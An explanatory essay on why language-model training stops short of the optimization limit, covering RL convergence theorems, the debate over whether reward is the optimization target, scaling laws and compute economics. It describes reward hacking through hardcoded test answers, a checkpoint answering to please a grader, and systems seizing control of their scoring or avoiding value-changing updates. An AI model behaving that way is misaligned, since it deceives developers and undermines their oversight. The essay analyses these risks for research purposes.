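# Why real training runs stop short of the optimization limit

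## What is the optimization limit, and why does it matter that training stops before it?

Developers train a large language model by running a program that adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, in many small steps. Each step is meant to improve a numerical objective. The *optimization limit* is the state that training would reach if it ran until no further step could improve that objective. Real runs end earlier. Yet several well-known arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rely on the prediction that training will produce something like the system that would score best on the objective. An argument of this kind is a *limit argument*, and how much weight it deserves depends partly on how far, and in what respects, real training falls short of the limit.

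### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model reads a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.11 if it gave it 90 per cent. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. Loss on new text never reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The *converged loss* of a model of fixed size is the lowest value this loss would reach with unlimited data and training.

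Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and each complete attempt, or *rollout*, is a random sample of what it could have done. A scoring procedure gives the rollout a reward, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The reward can come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer, which makes it a *verifiable reward*, or from a second model that has learned to imitate human judgements. In both cases it is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the developers want. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists shortcuts, memorized solutions and over-optimization against imperfect evaluators among the problems that a good reward design has to prevent. Developers save copies of the weights during the run, and each copy is a *checkpoint*.

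RL theory treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. In a toy case, the task is to write a function, and the reward is 1 if the function passes a test on three inputs and 0 otherwise. The model has only two possible outputs. It can write a general function, which passes 80 per cent of the time because of occasional bugs, or hardcode the three expected answers, which always passes. Before RL, it hardcodes once in a hundred attempts. The policy with the highest expected reward hardcodes every time. The developers wanted a working function, so hardcoding is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high proxy reward in a way the developers did not intend.

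*KL divergence* measures how far a policy has moved from an earlier one, the *reference policy*. If $p$ is the new probability of hardcoding, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p \ln\frac{p}{0.01} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.99}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Chance of hardcoding | Expected reward | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.802 | 0 |
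| 10% | 0.820 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.998 | 4.50 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 4.61 |

If a run stops at 10 per cent, the model mostly behaves honestly, whereas someone reasoning from the bottom row would predict that it never does.

### The argument from the limit

Applied to RL, the basic limit argument goes like this:

1. RL changes a model in the direction of higher expected reward.
2. For some RL algorithms there are convergence theorems: proofs that the algorithm ends at an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats.
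3. So a system that trains for long enough will collect as much reward as its tasks allow.
4. Across many varied tasks, the surest way to do that is to work out what earns reward and do it, and where a system can seize control of the scoring, seizing it pays best of all. Enough training therefore yields a system that maximizes reward, or cares about it.

The theorems cover only behaviour on the training tasks. The last step goes beyond them, to motives and to what the system would do outside those tasks. The theorems also hold under conditions very different from those in which a language model is trained.

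Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same condition for SARSA, a closely related algorithm. Learners usually meet it by acting at random with a small probability that shrinks gradually to zero. A language model can't meet it in practice because there are too many possible replies to sample each one even once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens.

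Most RL on language models uses policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that these methods can also reach the global optimum if the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, and if each update uses the exact gradient, averaged over all possible rollouts rather than estimated from a sample. They also proved that the speed of the basic methods unavoidably depends on how well the starting states cover the states an optimal policy would visit. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because the best policy a network can represent may not be the best possible policy. The convergence proof in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei and colleagues, 2020) requires every state to have some chance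 of being a starting state. If training never starts in a state and no other state leads to it, the gradient there is zero and the policy's behaviour in that state doesn't change.

Even when all of this holds, the limit is infinitely far away in parameter space. A language model turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives any option a probability of exactly zero. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that such a policy becomes optimal only as some of its parameters go to infinity. In the toy case, with a single parameter $\theta$ and $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the expected reward is $0.8 + 0.2p$ and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $0.2\,p(1-p)$. The slope is steepest at even odds and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Starting from even odds and following the exact gradient,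 the policy takes about nine times as long to reach 99.9 per cent hardcoding as to reach 99 per cent. The beginning can be even slower. Reaching even odds takes about 9,000 times as long from one in a million as from one in a hundred.

Larger problems can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks on which the number of steps is at least

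$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the time horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. This happens with exact gradients and a favourable start. These are worst cases, though, and the slowness belongs to the particular algorithm. For a variant called the natural policy gradient, Agarwal and colleagues proved that $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps suffice to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, however many states there are. So theory gives no general reason to think that the limit is out of reach in principle. It gives good reason not to assume that a long run has come near it.

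### Turner's objection

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, attacked the inference from both ends. Turner, an alignment researcher, was writing about policy gradient methods, whose update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken at step $t$, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward of the whole rollout. Reward is a multiplier that sets how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation produced the rollout. Nothing in the formula puts a representation of reward, or a desire for it, into the network. Turner describes this as reward chiseling cognition into the model. For example, if people press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, they strengthen whatever the robot was computing at the time, which probably involved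 rubbish and bins. Even if the robot later learns that the button exists, it has not been reinforced for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to press it.

The other half of the objection concerns exploration. If a convergence theorem applied, a learner would have to discover that cocaine is rewarding and then travel across the world to get it, but people can foresee addiction and decline to try it. Turner adds that an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

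There is a theorem close to that last remark. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents whose expected reward converges, in every computable environment, to the best available from wherever they find themselves. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Provided that no course of action yields near-maximal reward for ever, any event you care to name will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible. Let the event be the agent's own destruction, and the agent ends up destroyed or else so confined that it could not destroy itself if it tried. (An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal under this definition, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.)

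The result assumes a single continuous run with no resets. Language models mostly train in sandboxes that reset for each rollout, so a ruinous action leads only to a low score. Exploration is still incomplete in that setting, but the reason is that there are too many things to try.

A language model is trained on text about reward, graders and RL before its first rollout, so thoughts about them can already be present for RL to reinforce. This undercuts the essay's premise that an agent learns the concept of reward late, after other habits have formed. OpenAI has described a training checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number and returned 4 because a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that preferred even numbers. This is an example of *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting to get it.

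### Is there a single limit?

Another objection is that "the limit of training" may not refer to any definite system. A mathematical limit requires a statement of what varies and what stays fixed, which arguments about the limit of training rarely include.

The optimization limit depends on the data, even when the data is infinite. In an RL run, the current policy generates the rollouts and the developers choose the mixture of tasks. Training on infinitely many mazes and a few programming problems would lead somewhere different from training on the reverse. Pretraining has no single limit either, because the result depends on whether training time or the amount of data goes to infinity first. A large enough network that trains forever on a fixed million pages ends up memorizing them. If the supply of fresh pages grows without end first, there is no fixed set to memorize, and the network has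 to learn the statistics of the source.

The theorems also assume that the update rule keeps running. They don't cover a system that could set its own learning rate to zero or avoid the experiences that would change it. Turner gave the example of an agent that has learned to like raspberries and sees a maze with a far more rewarding blueberry inside. It predicts that eating the blueberry would change its tastes, so it stays out, and the update never happens. Jacob Cannell replied in the essay's comments that an agent able to foresee the update would also foresee the reward, and would go in. Who is right depends on whether the agent chooses by predicted reward or by the tastes it has already acquired, which is the point in dispute.

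Limit arguments can still be useful. The highest attainable reward is well defined for a fixed set of tasks, a fixed scoring rule and an update rule the model cannot change. But these conditions have to be specified, and a prediction made under one specification does not automatically hold under another.

### The reply from selection

Some people defend the weaker claim that if training selects hard enough for X, the resulting system may well pursue X or something near it, even if training never converges on the optimal policy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. In his view, incomplete exploration would prevent this only if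 the reward matched task completion perfectly, which it never does in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that the mismatches need not be large, since a model training on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by predicting which answer the rater will like most.

Turner's general answer to selection arguments was that they prove too much. The same reasoning would predict that humans mostly want genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it, but humans mostly want other things. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanied reward in training. If the goal was always the only red object in the room, training selected just as strongly for reaching red objects. This answer is strong when the tasks are narrow, but it weakens as they multiply, because fewer features accompany reward on every task.

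In another comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes observed that a small advantage in reward may not decide the outcome, since regularization (a pressure towards simpler or smaller weights) can favour a policy that scores slightly worse. Richard Ngo, also commenting, noted that an agent may acquire goals other than reward well before convergence. He wondered why we should focus on optimal policies, if those were what Christiano's claim was about. That seems to me the right question to ask of any argument about the limit. It is partly an empirical question, because the answer depends on how much selection real runs apply, including the selection developers add when they choose where to stop.

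Reaching the optimization limit would not settle what motivates a system. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motivations that would all produce roughly the best possible behaviour in training. One is reward-seeking. Others are a desire to be the system that developers deploy, a long-term aim that the system serves by scoring well for now, and a collection of narrower drives that together produce the same behaviour. Which one emerges depends on properties other than score, such as simplicity. So the strongest form of step 4, that the system will care about reward, does not follow from reaching the limit. We can still expect stronger selection to leave less room for habits that reduce reward on the training tasks.

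### Three distances from the limit

A run can fall short of the limit in three respects, and they vary separately.

The *loss gap* is the difference between a model's loss at the end of pretraining and its converged loss, in nats per token. It affects arguments about the limit of reward optimization only indirectly, through the model's starting point for RL. A model that predicts text better starts RL with more strategies within reach and a better understanding of how people test and grade.

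The *reward gap* is the difference between the average proxy reward a model earns on its training tasks and the highest average that any policy could earn. In the toy case, a run that stops at even odds has an expected reward of 0.9 out of a possible 1, so its reward gap is 0.1. Verifiable rewards often have an obvious maximum. For example, a program cannot do better than pass every test. When a neural network assigns the reward, nobody may know what the highest-scoring answer would look like.

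The *exploration gap* consists of the strategies that training never sampled and so never scored. The reward curve can go flat while this gap remains. Suppose the toy model had begun with a one-in-a-billion chance of hardcoding, and the run had used a million rollouts. The chance that even one rollout contained hardcoding would be about one in a thousand. The reward would almost certainly level off at 0.8, and a developer who took that value for the limit would be wrong by 0.2. The most alarming predictions in the limit argument, such as a system taking control of its own scoring, concern strategies that may be just as rare at the start, unless pretraining has made them likely.

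## How far is a language model from its lowest possible loss when pretraining ends?

Pretraining usually ends with a model's loss a few per cent above the value it would converge to. Training the same model for longer could narrow that gap, but with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model stopped earlier reaches a lower loss.

### Why efficient training stops early

Pretraining takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters (weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the model's size therefore halves the amount of text it can train on. The best split lies somewhere between a small model trained on so much text that its size limits it and a huge model trained on so little that it has barely begun to learn.

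Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out where. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the loss with

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

where $S$ is the number of weight updates and $N_c$ and $S_c$ are constants. The second term vanishes as training goes on, so the first term is the converged loss. Making the model 1 per cent larger shrinks the first term by 0.076 per cent, and making the run 1 per cent longer shrinks the second by 0.76 per cent. If one of these steps removes more nats than the other, moving computation towards it lowers the loss. They balance when the second term is a tenth of the first, which means that efficient training stops about 10 per cent above the converged loss.

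Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers at the time typically trained a model until its loss was within about 2 per cent of its converged value. An efficient run reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 per cent less computation. The saving comes from skipping the slow end of training. Under their formula, a model needs about eight times as many updates to get within 2 per cent of its converged loss as to get within 10 per cent.

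The 10 per cent figure is the same at every scale only because the formula gives an infinitely large model a loss of zero, which would mean it predicts text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must level off eventually.

### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with

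$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is the unpredictability of the text itself. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss a model with $N$ parameters would have even after unlimited training, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from stopping after $D$ tokens. The converged loss is therefore $E + A/N^{\alpha}$, and the loss gap is $B/D^{\beta}$. The published coefficients are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

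For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. The converged loss is 1.773, and the run ends at 1.937, about 9 per cent higher. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.175 and 0.084. The converged loss is 1.865, and the run ends at 1.949, about 4.5 per cent higher. Training the smaller model took about a fifth more computation and brought it closer to its own converged loss, but its final loss was slightly higher than Chinchilla's.

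Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts and refitted the formula. They found that rounding had biased the published coefficients and that the original fitting program had stopped before it converged. The table gives the loss gap as a percentage of converged loss under each set of coefficients. It includes Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

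| Coefficients | Gopher | Chinchilla | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 12.6% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |

The bottom row deserves the most weight because the refitted formula agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate the best split of a compute budget. Both methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original coefficients imply about 70. Chinchilla therefore probably finished closer to 4 per cent above its converged loss than to 9 per cent.

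The choice of coefficients matters even more when estimating how long a model must train to get very close to its converged loss. Bringing a 70-billion-parameter model within 1 per cent would take 60 trillion tokens by the refitted formula and nearly 4,000 trillion by the published one. The Llama figures are even less certain, because the longest runs used to fit the formula had about 500 billion tokens. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that the formula is not flexible enough to describe very long runs.

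When the formula includes a floor, $E$, efficient training no longer stops at a fixed percentage above the converged loss. The percentage falls as budgets grow, because the size and data terms shrink together while $E$ stays constant. With the refitted coefficients, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens would finish about 1.5 per cent above its converged loss.

### Why a finished run looks converged

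A loss curve doesn't show how far a model is from its lowest possible loss. The curve often drops near the end of a run and then flattens. It flattens because developers usually lower the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update, towards zero. With such small updates the model hardly changes, even if it still has a lot to learn.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, explain the late drop with a simplified model in which the loss is shaped like a bowl and every update contains random noise. After a fraction $t$ of the run, the expected loss above the bottom of the bowl is

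$$\frac{h\sigma^2}{4\tau}\left(1-e^{-2t/\tau}\right) + \frac{h}{2}\,e^{-2t/\tau}\,\theta_0^2$$

where $h$ is the steepness of the bowl, $\sigma^2$ the amount of noise and $\theta_0$ the starting distance from the bottom. The optimizer in effect averages its updates over a stretch of the run, and $\tau$ is the length of that stretch, which grows as the learning rate falls. The first term is the loss from jitter, and the second is what the model has still to learn. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter, so the loss drops. It also makes the second term shrink more slowly, so whatever the model has not learned by then mostly stays unlearned.

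*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that shows both effects. During the first phase of training an 8-billion-parameter model, the developers made side branches that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate in each. Benchmark scores rose quickly in every branch once the rate began to fall. The first branch on its own would have looked like a finished model, but the main run kept improving. In the second phase, scores jumped again when the developers lowered the rate after about 10 trillion tokens.

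Better text can cause part of such a jump. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of 6.4 trillion tokens, mostly at a constant learning rate, followed by a stage of 1.4 trillion more carefully chosen tokens in which the rate falls. But in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the data stayed the same throughout, and performance still improved considerably as the rate fell. Some developers now get the benefit without lowering the rate during pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, five of which were trained at a constant rate to the end of pretraining. The developers then averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints, which cancels much of the jitter.

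The reverse mistake is to treat a loss from the middle of a run as the loss of a shorter run. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had misled Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended that, given ten times as much computation, developers make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a different cause. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model, and in tiny test runs this omission alone was enough to reproduce the disagreement. Both the Kaplan and Hoffmann groups still concluded that efficient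 training stops short of the lowest possible loss.

### Why developers overtrain small models

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but that number depends on the set-up. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found an optimum of about 4.6 in small experiments with a different optimizer. Most developers of small models deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter than either optimum, which is called *overtraining*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they want a small model that is cheap to run.

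A trained model uses about $2N$ operations to process each token, so larger models take more computation to run. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that a model trained at 234 tokens per parameter can reach the same loss as one trained at 20 with 62 per cent fewer parameters, but 67 per cent more training computation. Compared with a 70-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller model saves enough computation in use to offset its extra training after processing about 4.5 trillion tokens. Doubling the training computation again would cut the parameter count by only about another 11 per cent.

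Many developers go much further than 234. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model, whatever its size, on over 30 trillion tokens and then on about 5 trillion more of higher quality. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were each trained on 22 trillion tokens.

| Model | Year | Tokens read in pretraining | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 2021 | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
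| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2025 | about 35 trillion | 1,100 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2025 | about 35 trillion | 8,800 |
| K2-Horizon, 32 billion | 2026 | 22 trillion | 680 |
| K2-Horizon, 3.7 billion | 2026 | 22 trillion | 5,800 |

Large models tend to be much less overtrained. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token. Its pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens, about 40 per parameter, or 640 per parameter in use. The formula above comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it gives no clear answer for a model like this.

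### Does overtraining make later training harder?

Developers almost always *fine-tune* a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Some experiments suggest that pushing the pretraining loss lower can make the fine-tuned model worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints from a single run of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After instruction training, it scored over 2 per cent worse than the earlier checkpoint on several benchmarks, level with a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

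In separate experiments with much smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can destroy more of what a heavily trained model has learned.

The harm from fine-tuning may come from lowering the learning rate during pretraining rather than from the number of tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) examined SmolLM3-3B, which was trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. The harm from fine-tuning rose suddenly when the rate began to fall. That evidence is correlational, but *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the schedule directly in models with 60 million parameters. Lowering the rate over the last 20 per cent of the run gave the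 lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5 per cent, the shortest period tested, gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

It is unclear whether this matters for larger models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) extrapolates from smaller models that a 1-billion-parameter model's ability to learn new material should start to decline after about 1.8 trillion training tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model's after about 9 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, and after fine-tuning it still beats similarly sized open models on most benchmarks. Any penalty at that size has therefore not prevented useful fine-tuning, though a version with less pretraining might have done better.

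*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares four models, with similarly inconclusive results. Among three of them, those with more tokens per parameter gained less from further training on recent text. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the least, though it had fewer tokens per parameter than two of the others.

If the effect is real, developers have a reason to stop pretraining before reaching the lowest possible loss, even with unlimited compute. They want the best model after fine-tuning, and the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss may not produce it.

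### When the data run out first

The definition of converged loss assumes an unlimited supply of new text. Real supplies are finite, and developers already repeat some of the best material. Chinchilla's training run made about 3.4 passes over its copy of Wikipedia, but less than one pass over most of its other sources. With too many passes, a model memorizes the text and its loss on new text rises. Developers can avoid this by stopping training when the loss on held-out text is lowest.

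Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for this situation. If the model is large and training stops at the best moment, the loss depends only on the amount of text:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Doubling the amount of training text lowers the loss by about 6 per cent. If the text is fixed, extra computation eventually stops lowering the loss, so the run ends at a limit set by the data, above the converged loss.

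Developers can stretch a limited supply of text by repeating it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text for up to about four passes was nearly as good as training on new text. The benefit of further passes faded towards zero.

The limit also depends on the training method, so a run that has stopped improving on its data may still have been able to reach a lower loss with a different method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train when the text is fixed and computation is unlimited. Adding more passes and more parameters eventually raised the loss on new text. When they increased weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, to about 30 times its usual level, the loss kept falling as model size grew. Combining the predictions of several separately trained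 models lowered it further. They estimated that the combined method, trained on 200 million tokens of text, could match a standard method trained on about five times as much.

Another response is to have models write more text. About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic. Synthetic text extends the supply but also changes what the model learns to predict. The predictor that achieves the lowest possible loss on a mixture of human and synthetic text is different from the one that achieves it on human text alone.

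### What a small loss gap says about behaviour

A gap of 4 per cent looks small because it is a percentage of the total loss, most of which is unpredictability that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that adding random tokens to the text would raise every model's loss without changing what the models had learned, so the distance from the floor, $E$, may be a more meaningful measure. With the refitted coefficients, Chinchilla finished 0.157 nats above $E$, and longer training could have removed almost half of that. For Llama 3 8B, longer training could have removed about 15 per cent of the distance, and the rest is due to the model's size.

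Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same amount of computation to train, and under the refitted formula their losses differ by only 0.026 nats, just over 1 per cent. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 for Gopher. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent against 29.5 when neither model saw any examples first. The two models also differed in some details of training. The average toxicity score of text they wrote without a prompt was nearly the same, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

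Two models with the same loss can also respond differently to later training. Watts and colleagues compared small models trained to equal pretraining loss with either a standard optimizer or a method that favors weights that can shift slightly without raising the loss much. The models trained with the second method consistently forgot less during fine-tuning.

A small gap does show that more pretraining on the same kind of text would change the model's predictions little on average, but rare cases barely affect that average. Suppose that on one token in every 100,000, a model gives the right token a probability about 150 times too low, an error of 5 nats. Correcting this would lower the average loss by 0.00005 nats, about one six-hundredth of the smallest gap in the first table. But if that token is the first step of an unusual strategy, the corrected model will try the strategy about 150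 times as often when reinforcement learning begins, which could determine whether training ever finds it.

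## How do cost and release schedules decide when a run ends?

A developer trying to get the most from a computing budget stops a run when the next unit of computation would be more useful for another experiment, a run with a newer method, or serving customers, even if the model is still improving.

### What the next unit of computation is worth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this trade-off in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei assumes that returns to training are log-linear, which means that multiplying the computation by a given factor always brings about the same improvement. If spending $C$ on training is worth $a \ln C$, the next dollar is worth $a/C$. If a dollar is worth $\lambda$ in its best other use, the developer should stop at

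$$C = \frac{a}{\lambda}$$

If the other uses become twice as valuable, the training budget halves, even though nothing about the model's learning has changed.

Amodei's example is a company that spends $100 billion a year on computation, half of it on training. Raising the training share to 70 per cent would multiply training computation by only 1.4. Under the logarithmic formula, going from $50 billion to $70 billion yields about a third as much improvement per dollar as going from $5 billion to $50 billion. Amodei suggested that the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or paying for better engineers. The numbers are simplified and describe a company's whole training budget, but the same reasoning applies to each run within it.

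Companies also have to buy computation before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei said that when demand exceeds the forecast, less computation is left for research. The research group Epoch AI, using press reports, estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion on research and development (R&D) compute and $2.7 billion on running models for users, which is not far from the even split in the example.

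Most R&D compute doesn't go into the models that companies release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share that went to final runs, including pretraining and later training. The figures for the two Chinese companies in the study draw on documents from their stock market listings.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
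|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40 per cent of its training total comes from a rough estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

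OpenAI could in principle have made its final runs of 2024 about ten times longer by giving up everything else, including its experiments. By Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponent, ten times as much text would have roughly halved a model's loss gap. But developers need experiments to learn which run is worth paying for. Google's guide *Determine the number of steps for each training run* advises against automatically training for as long as resources allow, and reserves the longest runs for models that might launch. It suggests that many questions can be answered at about 10 per cent of that length, though the answers may not hold for the full run.

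### Why GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in which stage of training gave the largest gain per extra dollar. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on everything after it, but in late 2024 new RL methods for reasoning made the later stage far more productive. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, $2 million of later training could match that performance after only $20 million of pretraining.

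This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't spend the other $180 million on RL. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the computation for experiments. Each increase in RL needs testing, which is slower on larger models, and rivals were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computation, once OpenAI had learned to use it productively.

Epoch AI inferred this from outside OpenAI. If it is right, GPT-5's RL stage ended because of a deadline and too little preparation, so the stopping point is weak evidence of how much more reward the model could have earned.

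### The longest run worth doing

Spending more on a run can mean using more chips or running them for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that runs should not exceed a certain length, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by time $T$. The computation that a dollar buys grows at a rate $g$ per year, and the developer is stuck with whatever is available at the start. A run of length $L$ then yields computation proportional to

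$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

Starting a training run earlier gives it more time, but starting later lets it use better hardware and algorithms. For a fixed end date, the best run length in years is $L = 1/g$, where $g$ is the yearly rate of improvement. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware alone improved at a rate of 0.281, which gives 3.6 years. Including better algorithms, which do more with the same computation, shortens this to 1.2 years. If budgets are also growing and the developer can't add chips during the run, the best length falls to 6.5 months.

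Epoch AI later updated its estimate of the longest sensible run to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, based on algorithms improving threefold each year and hardware 1.35-fold. Leading developers' runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around 2027.

A run can miss the optimal length by a few months and lose little. With these growth rates, a six-month or twelve-month run loses only about 6 per cent of the achievable computation, while a three-month run loses a third and a two-year run more than half. The argument is therefore much more useful for ruling out very long runs than for predicting when a particular run will stop.

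Developers don't seem to reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, based on work from 2023, tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which contradicted only the strictest version of the limit. But the runs used chips that were 2.54 years out of date on average, at roughly twice the cost per calculation of the best available. If developers had been trading chip efficiency against run length, longer runs would have used less efficient chips, but they didn't. People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, said progress was too unpredictable to plan around. The theory also has problems because new chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a short run by a few months usually brings no better hardware, and because chips keep their value after the run ends.

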